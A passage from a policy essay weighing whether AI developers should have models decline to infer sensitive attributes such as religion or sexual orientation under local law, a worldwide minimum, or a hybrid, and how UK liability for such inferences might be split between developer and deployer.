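| 0.2 | 0.14 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 931 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 5 |

The first row might describe an employer that takes locations from its personnel records. The third uses roughly GPT-4's error rate in 2023 at inferring from Reddit users' comments where they lived. The error rate could be lower here, because the right country is easier to name than the right city and newer models are better, or higher, because a few work messages may contain fewer clues. The last row suits an attribute that most places restrict. Religion could be one, since seven of the eight privacy laws compared earlier list it, but s would fall if many requests came from India.

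The formula can also show when a developer should use local rules at all. Answering everywhere causes a loss of sh. With s = 0.2 and e = 0.05, local rules cause a smaller loss once h/b is above about 0.2, so they are the best of the three options over a very wide range of h/b.

A developer can also have the model decline whenever the location is doubtful, which reduces forbidden answers but increases needless refusals. Suppose this cuts the rate of forbidden answers from 5% to 1% in places that ban the inference, and raises the rate of needless refusals from 5% to 20% elsewhere. If 200,000 of a million requests come from places with a ban, the policy prevents 8,000 forbidden answers and loses 120,000 useful ones. That is worthwhile if a forbidden answer does more than 15 times as much harm as a useful one does good, which is probably true for guesses about HIV status but almost certainly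 not for guesses about accent.

### Where the state is the danger

The formula assumes that a guess does harm only where the law forbids it, which is badly wrong for some attributes. At the end of 2025, about 65 countries criminalised consensual same-sex relations, and about a dozen had laws that allow, or may allow, the death penalty for them. Mali criminalised these relations in 2024 and Burkina Faso did so in 2025, while courts in Namibia and Saint Lucia struck down laws against them. The Pew Research Center counted 22 countries that had laws against apostasy (leaving a religion) in 2019, and Sudan has since repealed its own.

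Some countries that punish people for their sexuality or religion also restrict data about it. Kenya's data protection act lists sexual orientation as sensitive, although its penal code punishes sex between men with up to 14 years in prison. Saudi Arabia's data protection law lists religious belief as sensitive, although its courts can impose the death penalty for apostasy. But privacy laws commonly exempt the police and the courts, whose guesses about these attributes would be the most dangerous.

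Adding this to the invented example changes the result a great deal. Suppose 100,000 of the 800,000 requests from permitting places come from countries that allow the guess and prosecute the people it identifies. A model following local rules would answer 95,000 of them. If each of these answers does as much harm as a forbidden one, the total is 105,000 harmful answers instead of 10,000, and the threshold falls from 76 to about 7. Better location data would hardly help, because even with no location errors the model would give 100,000 harmful answers that local law allows.

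A developer that declines to guess personal attributes isn't overruling a country's criminal code, though a defender of local law could argue that it is, and that a foreign company has no business doing so. The police can still investigate, and prosecutors still have to find evidence; the developer only refuses to supply suspects. The defender's argument is stronger if the developer also hides the refusal or falsely tells users that the country's law requires it.

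### A worldwide minimum that local law can only tighten

A hybrid policy would keep a short worldwide list of attributes the model declines to infer, chosen mainly by how dangerous their exposure would be. Each country's law could add attributes to that list but not remove any.

In the earlier example of countries A, B and C, the developer's universal list missed caste in B and age in C. Under the hybrid, the model declines to guess caste in B and age in C, but it can still guess age in B and caste in C. The only other guesses it blocks are those the universal list already blocked. When the developer adds country D, whose law covers political opinion, only users and colleagues in D notice a change.

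Location errors also matter less, because the model declines to infer the colleague's sexual orientation whether it places them in Leeds or Lahore. Errors affect only the attributes added by local rules, where the harm is usually lower and the case for local rules is strongest.

"Only tighten" also has a weakness, because a government can use a restriction to protect itself. If a legislature banned guesses about the wealth of public officials, the hybrid would apply the ban in the country whose journalists most need the answer. Users elsewhere could still ask, and an honest notice would at least tell local users that the model declined because of the law. A developer who found that unacceptable would have to decide which restrictions to obey.

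The minimum fails more seriously when local law requires or relies on an inference. An employer in Northern Ireland may infer missing community backgrounds to monitor discrimination. If the minimum includes religion, the model refuses to help, and no local rule can change that. Age is less of a problem, since a developer can leave it out of the minimum and use a separate system for the checks that child-safety laws require.

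Allowing local law to loosen the minimum would be worse. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 required people to report anyone they reasonably suspected of homosexuality, until the Constitutional Court struck that duty down in 2024. The duty applied only once someone had a suspicion, so it didn't quite require anyone to infer a person's sexuality, but a model that answered "probably gay" could have created that suspicion. Even a user who was merely curious would then have been legally required to go to the police.

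Both laws concern an attribute that belongs in the minimum, so a rule based only on attributes can't distinguish them. The developer would need narrow exceptions by purpose, such as one for inferences that produce group totals for measuring discrimination. The Ugandan duty would not qualify because it names individuals and exposes them to prosecution. That distinction is sound, but it comes from the developer's principles and not from local law, so the objection about a company's authority still applies, though less broadly. If a government insists on an inference that the minimum forbids, the developer has to refuse and risk a penalty, or leave the market. A refusal may put local deployers at greater risk than the developer, since the police can reach their staff.

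### Developer or deployer

In Britain, the duty to decline currently falls mostly on the organisation that uses the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) explains that the UK laws that could cover AI apply mainly at deployment, and that regulators can't test a system before its release or stop the release. An employer in Leeds that asks the model about an employee's religion therefore faces much more legal risk than the company that trained the model to answer.

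The full report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), finds that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence in proportion to their role and the gravity of the risk, and systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval in advance.

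The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, is more content with existing law. Freshfields (2026) reports that its statement of 7 July found English law generally capable of dealing with harms from AI. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability, with negligence covering cases where no contract does. Large developers also use contracts to pass the risk to small customers. The colleague has signed nothing with either company, so the contract between them may settle who pays without making the guess any less likely.

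By the committee's own principle, the developer and the firm using the model should share the duty, because each knows things the other doesn't. The developer knows what the model can infer, can train it to decline, and can spread the cost of legal research over millions of users. A firm with thirty employees can't track the privacy law of a dozen countries, but it knows which country each employee works in and why a manager is asking, which the developer can only guess.

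The developer could therefore be responsible for the worldwide minimum and for an accurate table of local additions, while the deployer supplies the location and the purpose. The developer would be at fault if the model guessed the colleague's religion because the table was out of date, and the employer would be at fault if it had entered the location as Texas instead of Leeds. When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, so it has both duties, including establishing the user's location, which it is badly placed to do. With a downloaded model, more of the responsibility falls on the deployer, because the developer can neither update the table nor see the requests.

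The British government has not adopted the committee's version. It had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments. Until the government adopts that version, the employer in Leeds has to rely on its contract, and should probably check whether the developer promises anything about guesses.
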